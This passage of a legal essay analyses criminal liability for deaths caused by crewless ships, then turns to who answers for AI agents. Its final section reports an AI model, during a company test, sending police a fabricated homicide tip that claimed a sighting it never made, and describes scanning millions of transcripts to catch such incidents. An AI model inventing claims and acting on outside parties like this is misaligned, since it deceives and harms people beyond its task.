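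The main argument against a low threshold is that human attention has limits, as the experiments on supervision showed. A low threshold could lead to convictions for lapses that most people would have made in the same position. It could also make operators less willing to speak to safety investigators, and make it easier for companies to blame an operator for a bad staffing plan.

Supporters of the lower standard can point out that negligence, in principle, already allows for human limits. The law compares the defendant with a reasonable operator, so if nine careful operators out of ten would have missed the boat, missing it was not negligent. But a court that knows someone died may overestimate how easy the danger was to notice. It may also base its standard on a rule rather than on what people can do. The Gothenburg court measured both men against the constant lookout that the collision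 rules require, a standard that one operator with three ships would breach on every shift.

The punishment also matters. Two conditional sentences after two deaths are a restrained response to a shared misunderstanding. The American statute allows up to ten years in prison for the same degree of fault. Judges can impose much less, but the maximum gives prosecutors considerable leverage in plea negotiations.

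Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is generally not criminally responsible for how the car drives itself. That protection ends if the car signals the person to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out.

A similar rule would suit ships better than either extreme. Ordinary negligence could be enough for a conviction, with a modest maximum sentence, when an operator ignores a clear alert, makes a private call on watch or disables an alarm without good reason. Prosecutors would have to prove gross negligence when an operator failed to notice something that the software also missed. The rule would need a minimum standard for alerts, including how much time they give the operator to respond. Otherwise a company could make its operators responsible for almost anything by setting the software to raise an alert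 whenever a detection was uncertain.

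## Considering charges against companies, managers and developers

A remote operator who misses an alert because three ships needed attention at once may have done nothing that deserves punishment. After a death, investigators should therefore also examine the decisions that put the operator in that position, including the decision to assign one person three ships. Managers may have made some of these decisions months earlier.

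### Faults above the operator

Prosecutors can use IMO's MASS Code as a rough guide to what a careful company does. The company's safety management system should cover every foreseeable mode of operation, the limits of the autonomous functions, and the stress on the people involved (II/11.2). The company should also document which tasks fall to it, to the ship and to the remote operations centre (II/5.7.2). This document matters because a separate company may run the centre under its own safety management system (II/11.3). A single collision could involve a shipowner, a ship manager, a centre operator and a software developer, each blaming the others.

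| Fault | What the Code expects | Evidence against managers |
|---|---|---|
| Too many ships per operator | Possibly a fresh review when a centre approved for one ship adds a second (II/6.4.2) | Drill results, operators' complaints, a staffing plan based only on cost |
| Known connection fault | Plans for keeping a minimum level of connection in an emergency (II/11.2.4.7) | Earlier dropouts that managers knew about and left unrepaired |
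| Poor training | The company identifies what training its people need (II/11.2.3) | Shifts that operators worked before finishing their courses |
| Unsafe software update | An extra survey after major changes, which may include updates that affect stability (II/5.2.2.4) | Failed tests, followed by a decision to release the update anyway |

The provision on updates is open to dispute because a company can call almost any update minor, even though a one-line change to the alert threshold could halve an operator's warning time. Whenever a ship's software changes, IMO also recommends re-evaluating the document that describes how the ship operates (II/8.2.5), with no exception for small changes.

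None of these faults is automatically a crime. A company that based its staffing on realistic drills and still got it slightly wrong was careless at most. Prosecutors will have a much stronger case if a warning reached somebody who had the power to act and did nothing.

### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On 6 March 1987 the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge in Belgium with its bow doors open. Water flooded the car deck, the ship capsized within minutes and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep in his cabin, and the officer who should have made sure they were closed did not. The master could not see the doors from the bridge and assumed they were shut. A public inquiry concluded that the company was "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom. Masters in the fleet had asked for a warning light on the bridge, but managers ashore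 had dismissed the idea.

Prosecutors charged the company, P&O European Ferries (Dover), and seven people with manslaughter. The judge accepted that a company could commit manslaughter. But CPS's *Corporate Manslaughter* explains that, under the law of the time, a company was guilty only if its "controlling mind", a senior individual who could be said to embody it, was personally guilty. In October 1990 the judge ordered the acquittal of the company and the five most senior defendants. He found too little evidence that any of the five should have recognised an obvious risk of the ship sailing with its doors open. Prosecutors then dropped the case against the other two.

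The court would not combine the failings of several managers to find a company guilty. This rule favoured large organisations. The owner of a firm with one boat probably gives the dangerous order personally, but in a fleet with separate managers for staffing, communications and software, each manager may know only part of the problem.

### Corporate manslaughter after 2008

Parliament replaced the rule with the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, which came into force in April 2008. An organisation is now guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed the victim. Senior management's role must be a substantial element in the breach. A breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected".

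Senior management means people who play significant roles in managing the whole or a substantial part of the organisation's activities, or in deciding how to manage them. The head of a remote operations centre would probably qualify if the centre ran most of the fleet. A shift supervisor probably would not, so giving a tired operator a third ship would probably not count as a senior management failure unless senior managers had encouraged or tolerated the practice.

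Prosecutors can now combine the failings of several people. Suppose one manager lets each operator supervise up to three ships, another cuts training from two weeks to two days, and a third tolerates a data link that drops out every night. Perhaps none of them was grossly negligent, but a jury could find that the company was. According to the CPS, senior management's failings do not have to be gross by themselves. The prosecution also does not have to prove a serious and obvious risk of death, so the reasoning that cleared the optometrist Honey Rose is much less useful to a company. Jurors may consider near misses, cost cutting and failures to follow the company's own procedures.

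The Act does not punish a company merely because someone died. Its *Explanatory Notes* (2007) rule out liability where management included reasonable safeguards. If a company set a sensible limit on ships per operator and checked that its centres kept to it, one supervisor who secretly broke the limit would not make the company guilty.

The Act applies to foreign companies, but the fatal harm must generally occur in the United Kingdom, in its territorial sea or aboard a British-registered ship. This requirement works poorly for crewless ships. If a crewless British ship sinks an Irish fishing boat 60 miles off Ireland, the Act does not apply, because the victims were not on a British ship. Extending the Act to deaths that British ships cause on other vessels would fill this gap.

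A convicted company faces a fine, which the sentencing guideline sets at between £180,000 and £20 million. The court can also order it to fix the failings that led to the death and to publicise its conviction. Individuals cannot be guilty of corporate manslaughter, even as accessories, so to convict a manager of homicide, prosecutors must prove that the manager personally committed gross negligence manslaughter. Most companies convicted so far have been small or medium-sized, perhaps because their senior managers are close to the work. Many operators of uncrewed vessels are also small, and may be at greater risk of conviction than a large shipping line.

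### The owner's duty to operate safely

A less serious charge is available even if nobody dies. *Merchant Shipping Act 1995, Section 100* requires a shipowner to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that the ship is operated safely. The section applies to British ships anywhere, and to foreign ships in British waters on their way to or from a British port. It also covers a manager with a management agreement, and a charterer who has taken over the whole ship. A company that runs only the control room would have to check whether its contract makes it a manager.

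The maximum penalty is two years in prison or an unlimited fine, or both. A company cannot go to prison, but another section of the Act makes directors and other senior officers guilty as well if the company's offence involved their consent, connivance or neglect.

The leading case on an earlier version of this duty involved a handover much like those in a control room. In September 1990 the Safe Carrier left port less than three hours after its new chief engineer joined, although he needed at least three days to get to know the ship. The engines broke down three times in the next 24 hours, as *Ensuring the Safe Operation of Ships* recounts, and there was no evidence of who had decided to sail so soon. The prosecution argued for strict liability, which would have made the company guilty without proof of fault by its management.

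The House of Lords rejected that argument in 1994, holding that the owner had to take reasonable steps but was not automatically liable for every mistake by the crew. After a bad handover between remote masters, prosecutors would therefore have to show what the company should have done to prevent it, such as setting a minimum briefing time. That requirement seems fair, and prosecutors should usually be able to meet it using company records.

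### Managers under the American statute

The US seaman's manslaughter statute makes owners and charterers guilty if their "fraud, neglect, connivance, misconduct, or violation of law" causes a death (U.S. Government Publishing Office, *Misconduct or neglect of ship officers*, 2010). If the owner or charterer is a corporation, an executive officer in charge of the ship's operation, equipment or navigation is guilty only if that officer "knowingly and willfully" caused or allowed the wrongdoing.

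Hilder and Creech (2019), in *Seaman's Manslaughter*, explain that an executive can meet this test by knowing of an unsafe condition and deliberately leaving it uncorrected, or by deliberately avoiding learning of it. An executive who knows that the ship's officers are negligent and lets them continue can also meet it.

An operator at the controls could therefore face prison for ordinary negligence, while the executive who chose the staffing level could be just as careless and commit no crime under this statute. The difference has some justification, because an executive sees less of what happens on a particular night. But an executive has more time to think, and one bad staffing decision can endanger people near every ship in the fleet.

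The best-known conviction of a manager ashore followed a crash in New York on 15 October 2003, when the Staten Island ferry Andrew J. Barberi hit a concrete pier at full speed, killing eleven people. Richard Smith, the assistant captain, had lost consciousness at the controls. A city rule required two qualified pilots in the wheelhouse when the ferry was under way, but the captain was elsewhere on board.

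Patrick Ryan, the city's director of ferry operations, had failed to enforce the rule. He pleaded guilty to seaman's manslaughter in 2005, and in January 2006 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison. Smith also pleaded guilty and received 18 months.

A remote operations centre could easily make the same mistake. Its approved plan might require two operators at night, but its managers might know that one usually works alone. However, Ryan was a city official, and the statute lists an "other public officer" alongside owners, so ordinary neglect was probably enough to convict him. A private company's manager in the same job might be guilty only if they acted knowingly and willfully, and might not count as an executive officer.

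### The Dali indictment

On 26 March 2024 the container ship Dali lost power twice in four minutes while leaving Baltimore and struck the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed, killing six construction workers. In May 2026 a court unsealed an indictment of two companies in the Synergy group, the private ship manager that operated the Dali, and Synergy employee Radhakrishnan Karthik Nair, the ship's technical superintendent. A technical superintendent oversees a ship's maintenance from ashore.

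The indictment contains 18 counts, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Indicts Operator and Supervisor of Dali on Multiple Criminal Charges* (2026). All three defendants are charged with conspiracy, misconduct causing death, failing to tell the Coast Guard about a hazardous condition, obstructing the NTSB's investigation and making false statements. The companies also face misdemeanour charges for pollution.

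Prosecutors accept that a loose wire probably caused the Dali's first blackout. They allege that the defendants relied on a flushing pump to supply fuel to two of the ship's four generators, although it was not designed to restart automatically after a blackout. The generators ran out of fuel and the ship lost power again. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Foreign Operators and Technical Superintendent of M/V Dali Indicted* alleges that, with the proper pumps, the ship would have regained power in time to pass safely under the bridge.

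Prosecutors say there were also warnings. Bloomberg Law's *Feds File Criminal Charges Over Maryland Key Bridge Collapse* reports an allegation that the ship had two blackouts in port the day before, which the defendants neither investigated nor reported. Prosecutors say two sister ships had the same pump problem. They also allege that Nair falsely told the NTSB he did not know about the Dali's use of the pump.

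The ship's chief engineer, Karthikeyan Deenadayalan, has admitted that he knew the arrangement was hazardous and failed to report it. He made the admission in an agreement that suspends his prosecution if he keeps to its terms. According to *Dali Chief Engineer Admits Criminal Conduct in Baltimore Bridge Allision* (Schuler, 2026), he also said that Nair had told him to send the charterer a "convincing" email about fuel consumption to avoid drawing attention to the pump. At trial, the defence could suggest that he had reason to blame the office because he wanted to avoid his own prosecution.

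Synergy denies wrongdoing. In its *Statement in Response to DOJ Indictment Relating to MV DALI* (2026), it accuses the department of "criminalising a tragic accident" and calls the pump irrelevant. It blames the loose wire on a manufacturer's hidden defect. It says the ship was about three ship lengths from the bridge and moving at 8.5 knots when the power failed, and that the collision was by then inevitable.

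The Dali is nearly 1,000 feet long, so by Synergy's figures it had about three and a half minutes. If proper pumps could have restored power and steering soon enough to miss the bridge, the pump may be a legal cause of the deaths even though the wire failed first. If they could not have, the homicide charges should fail. The NTSB called the use of the pump "inappropriate" and linked it to the second blackout, but that does not settle whether the ship could have missed the bridge with proper pumps.

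It may also be unclear whether the statute covers Nair. The defence could rely on Kaluza to argue that he was not one of the people running the ship. It could add that Synergy managed the Dali but did not own it, and that a superintendent is not an executive officer. Prosecutors could answer that federal law also punishes anyone who aids or causes another person's crime. The case against the companies is simpler in one respect, because prosecutors do not have to show fault by a controlling mind. Federal courts have long held companies responsible for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit.

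WCBM's *Key Bridge collapse* (2026) reports that the two companies pleaded not guilty on 31 July 2026. A seven-week trial is due in October 2027, but the government believes Nair is in India. He faces up to ten years in prison on each count of misconduct causing death. The companies face probation and a fine of up to twice the gain or loss. The indictment puts the loss at $5 billion or more, so the fine could in theory exceed $10 billion. The ship's owner, Grace Ocean, faces no criminal charges, according to AP (2026).

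### The software developer

Equipment suppliers can be hard to hold responsible, even in civil courts. Insurance Journal's *Shipbuilder, Baltimore Officials Seize Upon Criminal Charges Against Dali Manager* (2026) reports that the Dali's builder, HD Hyundai Heavy Industries, blames the operator for misusing the fuel system and cites the indictment in support. The ship's owner and operator sued the builder, but in August 2026 an American court ruled that the case should be heard elsewhere, according to The Maritime Executive's *US Court Says Dali Lawsuit Against Hyundai Should Be Heard Elsewhere*.

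II/10.5 of the MASS Code recommends that software on autonomous ships be auditable and traceable to the entities that develop, deploy or operate it. Those entities should have accountability mechanisms, including audits and impact assessments, throughout the software's life. A developer that followed these recommendations carefully could show investigators which version was running, what tests it had passed and who approved its release. But the provision creates no offence, and because it refers to "entities", the software may be traceable only to a company rather than to an individual engineer.

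A duty of care may be the easiest element to prove in England. Since 1932, manufacturers have owed a duty to people their products could foreseeably injure, and the 2007 Act covers duties connected with supplying goods or services. A developer that sells collision avoidance software can foresee that a serious fault might kill someone in a small boat. It could still argue that it sold an aid for trained operators, and that the shipowner decided to let one person use it to supervise three ships.

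Gross fault is harder to prove, because all complex software has defects and careful testing does not find every one. A system's failure to detect an unusual boat in unusual light would rarely be enough. The case would be much stronger if tests had shown that the system often missed kayaks at dusk, and managers had released it anyway while telling the shipowner that it detected all small craft. A flag state's approval would help the developer's defence, unless the developer had hidden the bad results to get it.

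Causation may be the hardest element to prove. Comité Maritime International gives the example of navigation algorithms that a team of hundreds wrote many years before an accident. It may then be impossible to prove that any human involved was at fault, even in a claim for compensation. Rerunning the software might prove that it failed to detect the boat, but prosecutors would also have to show that proper development would have prevented the failure. The developer could have a further defence if the shipowner changed the settings or used the system in waters it was not designed for.

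Individual engineers are unlikely defendants. The American seaman's manslaughter statute does not list developers, and an engineer who reported a software fault may have had no power to stop the release. The manager who read the report and released the software is a better target, if prosecutors can prove what the manager knew.

Prosecutors may find it easier to prove deception than homicide. After two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, American prosecutors charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the aviation regulator about the aircraft's flight control software, but not with manslaughter. In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation, in return for a deferred prosecution. A jury acquitted the one Boeing employee who stood trial, a former chief technical pilot. A charge of deceiving a flag state about test results would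 likewise not require proof of who caused a death, but it would not hold anyone responsible for the death.

### Strict liability and regulatory penalties

These difficulties have led some to prefer strict liability. Comité Maritime International sets out the case for applying it to owners of autonomous ships in civil law. Strict liability makes claims easier for victims and puts the cost on whoever benefits from the technology and can best prevent accidents. The objections are that two ships could behave identically but only the owner of the autonomous one would be liable, and that owners might conceal that a ship was in autonomous mode.

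Strict liability is more troubling in criminal law, where a conviction implies blame. A good compromise is an offence that presumes fault but lets the company prove it took proper care. Britain's offence of breaking the collision rules already works this way for owners and masters. Britain's workplace safety law also imposes duties on people who design or supply equipment for use at work, and they too must prove they did what was reasonably practicable. But that law applies only in limited ways to ships at sea, and software sold alone may not count as equipment.

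Legislators could create a similar offence for navigation software. Developers would have to test how it responds to small boats, report dangerous failures to every customer and keep old versions for investigators. A regulator could penalise a breach before anyone died, and could suspend approval of the software across a whole fleet. This would probably prevent more deaths than an occasional manslaughter trial, because most dangerous software will cause near misses before it causes a death.

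The reply is that fines alone do not reflect the seriousness of a death. If a company knowingly ran a ship with a failing data link and two people drowned, punishing it only for poor maintenance would ignore the deaths. A large company may also treat fines as a business cost, which it passes on to shareholders or customers. Even the top of the British guideline range for corporate manslaughter, £20 million, is far less than the $2.25 billion for which the Dali's owner and operator settled with Maryland.

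A corporate manslaughter conviction, unlike a regulatory fine, publicly identifies the company's management as a cause of the death. This is a good reason to keep homicide charges for the worst cases, but not to use them for every fatal defect. Managers who knew of the danger and could have stopped the ship should also face personal charges, since a fine on the company may cost them nothing.

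## A worked case: a lost connection, a collision and two deaths

No court is known to have tried anyone for a death caused by a crewless ship, so this section uses an invented case to show how the six questions fit together. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) provides a good starting point. In its example, a remote operator sees that a crewless cargo ship is going to hit a crewed vessel, but the connection fails before the operator can turn the ship. Collision avoidance software takes over. In heavy rain, with salt on the camera lenses, it cannot classify the other vessel in time, and several people die.

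### Four kinds of responsibility

Porter and colleagues are engineers, lawyers and philosophers at the University of York. They think arguments about such accidents go wrong when people use "responsible" in different senses without noticing. They distinguish four senses, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

| Kind | When a person or company is responsible in this sense |
|---|---|
| Causal | They were a cause of the event, though not necessarily the only or main one. |
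| Role | The task or duty belongs to their job. It should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with their other duties. |
| Legal | For a crime, they did the prohibited act with the required mental element. For civil negligence, they breached a duty of care and so caused harm within its scope. |
| Moral | They were a cause, could have chosen otherwise and could have foreseen the result. They deserve blame if they also fell short of a moral duty or standard. |

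In this scheme, a cause is a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the event. Here the set consists of a failed connection, a ship on a collision course, software that does not turn the ship and an operator who cannot turn it. The failed connection would not sink the boat without the other conditions.

A person must be a cause of a death to be legally or morally responsible for it, but being a cause is never enough, and nor is having a duty. Software can be a cause and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues do not treat it as legally responsible, because no legal system recognises it as a legal person, or as morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act differently. When software fails to turn a ship, investigators therefore have to trace the failure to the people and companies behind the software.

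The most useful addition to the six questions is the check on roles. Porter and colleagues would ask whether anyone could have done the operator's job before asking, as a prosecutor normally does, whether the operator did it. They give instant takeover of a self-driving vehicle as an example of a task people cannot realistically perform.

### The facts and the arithmetic

On a rainy morning, a crewless cargo ship is travelling along a coast at 14 knots under remote control. The company that owns it also runs the remote operations centre. Ahead, two people are hauling nets in a small, stationary fishing boat that shows the right signals. The ship's camera can pick out a boat of that size at about one nautical mile. Unlike in the York story, nobody ashore has seen the boat when the connection fails at two miles.

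The cameras are clean, and the software found nearly all the small boats in its tests. The backup connection took 30 seconds when the company measured it. It now takes three minutes because the satellite provider changed something two days ago, and the company has not yet found out.

The boat is not moving, so the closing speed is simply the ship's speed:

- Time to impact: 2 ÷ 14 = 0.143 hours, which is 514 seconds or about 8.6 minutes.
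- Time lost: 40 seconds before the alarm sounds, 90 seconds to diagnose the fault and 180 seconds to connect the backup, which makes 310 seconds.
- Time left: 514 − 310 = 204 seconds, or about 3.4 minutes.
- Distance left: 14 × 204 ÷ 3,600 = 0.8 miles.

The operator has only part of the 3.4 minutes in which to act. Suppose the ship's trials show that it has to begin a hard turn at least 0.4 miles from the boat to avoid it. The ship covers that distance in 103 seconds, which leaves the operator 101 seconds to see the boat, understand the danger and order the turn.

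| Time | Miles to the boat | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | 2.0 | The connection fails and the software takes over |
| 10:00:40 | 1.8 | The alarm sounds at the operator's desk |
| 10:02:10 | 1.5 | An attentive operator has diagnosed the fault and starts the backup |
| 10:05:10 | 0.8 | The backup connects and the pictures return |
| 10:06:51 | 0.4 | Last useful moment to turn |
| 10:08:34 | 0 | Collision |

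The software detects a weak echo, classifies it as a wave and holds its course. Both people on the boat drown.

### The six questions in order

The duty roster, the manning document and the control log all name the same person, who was both master and remote operator. British guidance for small uncrewed vessels allows for this. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's notice *MGN 703 information concerning the training and competence of remote operators* defines a remote operator as any suitably experienced person engaged in the work, "including the Master".

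The operator remained in command after the connection failed, because software can take over the controls but cannot serve as master. But the operator was unable to intervene for more than five minutes, and the MASS Code says a master should always be able to. Under III/17.2.5 of the Code, connectivity should stay "at capacity" after a single failure. On a strict reading, even the 30-second gap the company expected does not meet that standard, so investigators would check what the flag state had accepted.

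**Jurisdiction.** This comparison of countries assumes that the collision happens in one country's territorial waters, the ship flies that country's flag, the control room is there and everyone involved is a national. Article 97 then causes no difficulty. If the boat had sunk 60 miles out and the operator were a foreigner, Article 97 might determine which countries could prosecute.

Whether someone ashore is liable still depends on how the offence is worded. English manslaughter and the Swedish offence of causing another's death both apply to a defendant ashore. The American seaman's manslaughter statute covers captains by title, but nobody has tested whether a captain ashore has duties "on such vessel". An operator who was not the captain would have a better defence under Kaluza.

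**Collision rules.** The ship had to keep clear of a boat engaged in fishing and did not. It is unsettled whether the software could lawfully serve as the lookout after the connection failed. Prosecutors would also question the ship's speed. At 14 knots, if a boat first shows on camera at one mile, the ship has 154 seconds before it is too late to turn. That is enough for someone who is watching, but with little time to spare.

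The fishermen also had to keep a lookout, and may not have done so. Even if they had seen the ship, they could not have known what it would do. Porter and colleagues point out that vessel tracking broadcasts a ship's position, course and speed but not its intentions.

**Opportunity to intervene.** Suppose investigators replay the morning with 20 of the company's operators, without telling them when the connection will fail, and 19 turn the ship in time. An attentive operator therefore had a good chance of saving the two people.

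Depending on the ship, an operator who regains control at 0.8 miles could order a crash stop instead of a turn. Baker pointed out that even if a crash stop had not prevented the Solong's collision, it would have slowed the ship and given the master longer to raise the alarm.

The margin is still thin, because an operator who needs 30 seconds to spot the boat and order the turn can lose only 71 seconds anywhere else in the sequence. Porter and colleagues would not hold the operator morally responsible for failing to send a command while the connection was down, but they ask whether the operator could have given a warning some other way. Here the operator could have radioed nearby vessels, or asked the coastguard to do it, as soon as the alarm sounded.

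**Level of fault.** English prosecutors must prove gross negligence, while Swedish prosecutors must prove only ordinary negligence. In the United States, the trial judge in the Conception case required gross negligence. On the captain's appeal, *USA v. Boylan* (Owens and Koh, 2026) held that seaman's manslaughter requires only ordinary negligence, as the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits had already decided. The statute uses the word "negligence", and Congress wrote "grossly negligent" into another maritime law when it wanted the higher standard.

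The court also thought the lower standard sensible because a captain has special obligations, and it quoted an old judgment about masters with thousands of helpless people in their care. This reasoning fits a crewless ship less well, since the only people in danger are on other vessels, but that is unlikely to help the operator much because the statute does not require the victim to be aboard.

Investigators looking at the company would examine the backup, the operator's workload, the software tests and the decision to let the ship continue at full speed. The company may have had no obligation to make the ship slow down or stop, because under II/8.3.3 of the Code, losing one system counts as merely a "degraded state" if the ship can stay within its approved limits. If the ship had dropped to 7 knots at once, the operator would have had about 12 minutes left when the backup connected, instead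 of 3.4. This ignores the time a ship takes to lose speed.

### Changing one fact at a time

**(a) The operator was attentive and followed procedure.** The operator radioed a warning, which nobody on the fishing boat heard, and started the backup. When the pictures returned, a ferry to starboard looked like the most urgent danger, so the operator checked it first. The operator noticed the fishing boat at 10:07:10, 19 seconds too late to prevent the collision, and ordered a turn.

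The operator was a cause of the deaths and had a duty to prevent them, but did not neglect that duty. Choosing which of two vessels to check first is an ordinary judgement, and the operator chose wrongly. The company and the developer had also taken reasonable care, so no homicide charge should succeed in any of the three countries. In England, the operator and the owner might have to prove that they took all reasonable precautions against breaking the collision rules. They have good evidence that they did, but no court has decided how far a master may rely on approved software.

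**(b) The operator was on a private call and missed the alarm.** The call began at 09:45 and ended after the collision. For the first 15 minutes the operator was supposed to be steering the ship but was not looking where it was going, which is close to what Motin did on the Solong. An English jury could find that the risk of death was obvious from what the operator knew before the connection failed. The defence would answer that the operator knew the software would take over if the connection failed.

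On causation, the defence would argue that ending the call might have made no difference, because the attentive operator in (a) did everything properly and still hit the boat. Nineteen successful replays out of 20 are strong evidence that it would have made a difference, but an English jury has to be sure. A conviction still seems more likely than not.

American prosecutors have a close precedent. In July 2010 Matthew Devlin, the mate of a towing vessel, was steering it on the Delaware River when its barge ran over a tourist boat and killed two passengers, aged 16 and 20. The U.S. Department of Justice's *New York Man Sentenced in Deadly Boat Accident* (2011) reports that he admitted using a phone and a laptop for personal matters for an extended period. He had also chosen to steer from a lower wheelhouse with a much poorer view. He pleaded guilty, gave up his licence and received a year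 and a day in prison. But Devlin was on board, so his case does not help prosecutors argue that the words "on such vessel" cover someone working remotely.

A Swedish court would probably convict too. The two men on the Misje Verde could at least cite a shared misunderstanding, and a private call is a much worse excuse.

**(c) The operator was watching six ships on company orders.** When the alarm sounded, the operator was dealing with a real emergency on another ship, and responded to the alarm two minutes later. The backup then connected at 10:07:10, when it was too late for a turn to help, so nothing the operator did afterwards could have made a difference.

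The role fails the test that Porter and colleagues set, because two of its tasks conflicted and nobody could have done both. They warn that such an operator can become a "liability sink", the legal counterpart of Elish's moral crumple zone. For example, the UK government's *RO Competency Tables* require trainees to be able to explain the operator's responsibility to intervene in autonomous functions. A prosecutor could produce the operator's training record without mentioning that the operator was also supervising five other ships.

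An English jury would probably acquit the operator. It might convict the company if senior managers had assigned six ships to each operator without testing that number, or had ignored complaints. The company could reply that the MUNIN project had suggested six, although the project's evidence was inconclusive. In the United States, the company could be guilty as owner through ordinary neglect, but its executives would be guilty only if they acted knowingly and willfully.

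This operator is most at risk of conviction in Sweden, because nobody watching six ships could meet the standard that the Gothenburg court applied. Being the master increases that risk, because a master could have refused the sixth ship.

**(d) Managers knew that the backup was slow.** They had seen three-minute delays for months and left the backup as it was. The operator behaved as in (a). With a 30-second backup, the pictures would have returned at 10:02:40, and the operator, taking the same two minutes to notice the boat, would have seen it at 10:04:40. That is 131 seconds before the last useful moment to turn, so causation is much easier to prove than for the private call.

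The fault is less clear. Managers could say that the software had passed its tests and that they saw the backup as a second layer of protection. An English jury might accept this from an individual manager but still convict the company. The offence of failing to operate a ship safely would be easier to prove against the company. American prosecutors could model their case on the Dali indictment, because it also alleges that people ashore left a ship unable to recover quickly from a failure. As in that case, a manager ashore might not count as an executive officer of the owner.

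A Swedish court cannot convict a company of a crime, but it can order the company to pay a corporate fine for a crime committed in its business. It can also convict a manager whose negligence caused the deaths.

**(e) The developer had hidden a detection fault.** Its tests showed that the software often classified low boats in rain as waves, but the developer told the shipowner that the software detected all small craft. The operator and the shipowner now have a strong defence, because they relied on a false assurance they had no reason to doubt.

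Prosecutors would have to show that disclosing the results would have made a difference. If the shipowner would have made the ship halve its speed whenever the connection failed in rain, the operator would have had more than enough time to act. If the shipowner would have changed nothing, the concealment may not have caused the deaths. Under English law, the developer could be guilty of corporate manslaughter, and a manager who personally concealed the results could be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter. A Swedish court might treat the concealment as conscious risk-taking, which can make the offence gross.

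The American seaman's statute does not list developers. Prosecutors could charge them with ordinary involuntary manslaughter, which Owens and Koh confirm requires gross negligence, but fraud would probably be easier to prove.

In the table, "settled" means that a statute or an appeal court has already answered the point. "Conjecture" is a forecast.

| Fact changed | England and Wales | United States | Sweden |
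|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Attentive operator | Settled: without negligence, nobody is guilty of homicide | Settled: same result | Settled: same result |
| (b) Private call | Conjecture: operator guilty of gross negligence manslaughter | Settled in three appeal courts: ordinary negligence is enough. Conjecture: the statute covers a captain ashore, and the operator is guilty | Conjecture: operator guilty of causing death |
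| (c) Six ships | Conjecture: operator acquitted; company guilty only if senior managers were grossly at fault | Conjecture: company guilty as owner; operator probably acquitted | Conjecture: operator at real risk of a light sentence; the manager who chose six may be guilty too |
| (d) Slow backup known | Conjecture: company guilty, at least of unsafe operation; individual managers less likely | Settled: executives must have acted knowingly and willfully. Conjecture: company guilty | Conjecture: managers guilty of causing death; company pays a corporate fine |
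| (e) Hidden fault | Conjecture: developer guilty if disclosure would have prevented the deaths | Settled: the seaman's statute does not list developers. Conjecture: fraud charge | Conjecture: those who hid the fault guilty, perhaps of the gross offence |

The forecasts for Sweden are the least certain, because the appeal in the Misje Verde case is still pending.

### When nobody is guilty

In (a), two people have died but nobody has committed homicide. Porter and colleagues argue that legal and moral responsibility for what an AI system does must trace back to people and institutions, unless responsibility can disappear. Many bereaved families would agree, and would find it hard to accept that a company can send out a ship with nobody on board, kill two people and not be convicted.

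This is not a defect in criminal law, because convicting the operator, the company or the developer would punish bad luck. The operator could not have known which vessel to check first, the company could not have known about a two-day-old change, and the developer had tested for small boats. Other operators would also learn nothing useful from a conviction, since the only lesson would be to check the other vessel first, and next time that could be the wrong one.

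The family's claim for compensation is separate from the question of criminal responsibility. In the York example, the victims' lawyer wins a civil claim against the ship's manufacturer. Here the owner and the manufacturer may both be able to show that they took proper care, which could leave the family with nothing in a country that requires proof of fault. Strict civil liability for the owner would fix this defect.

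The acquittal in (a) also depends on the backup having been slow for only two days. If it had been slow for two months and the company had never tested it, the managers would have been unaware of the delay only because nobody had checked. Under III/17.2.9 of the MASS Code, companies should monitor how well their connections perform. An American jury could convict such a company as owner for ordinary neglect, but an English jury would probably acquit it of corporate manslaughter unless there had been earlier warnings.

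## What this suggests for people who supervise AI agents

A ship's master is the one named, qualified human who is always responsible for the ship, and in return the master should have information, time, authority and a working override. IMO's MASS Code keeps this arrangement for ships with nobody aboard. Da Luz adds that someone who merely receives or confirms the software's output is not overseeing it.

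People who supervise AI agents have no such bargain. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks with many steps, such as writing code, paying invoices or filling in online forms, with little human input between steps. If an agent causes serious harm, prosecutors will have to work out who was supposed to be in charge of it, and often nobody will have decided that beforehand.

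### A false murder tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was running a test in which the model made up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carried them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. The tip was marked as spam and never reached detectives, so it did no known damage.

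A person who sent the same tip could have been charged, because Pennsylvania makes it a misdemeanour to pretend to give the police information about a crime while knowing that you have none. But software cannot be charged, and nothing published suggests that anyone at Anthropic knew about the tip when the model sent it.

The test's equivalent of a ship's master might have been the engineer who started it, the person who wrote the instructions or the manager who let it run on the live internet. On a ship, a duty roster and a manning document would have narrowed this down, but no rule required Anthropic to keep equivalent records.

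Nobody could have watched the test the way an officer watches a radar. Anthropic runs each test task hundreds or thousands of times, according to Park's *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), a Korean summary of the company's report. Anthropic found most of the incidents by going back through transcripts, the records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. A person who spent one minute on each flagged transcript and worked 1,800 hours a year would need about 85 years to read them all.

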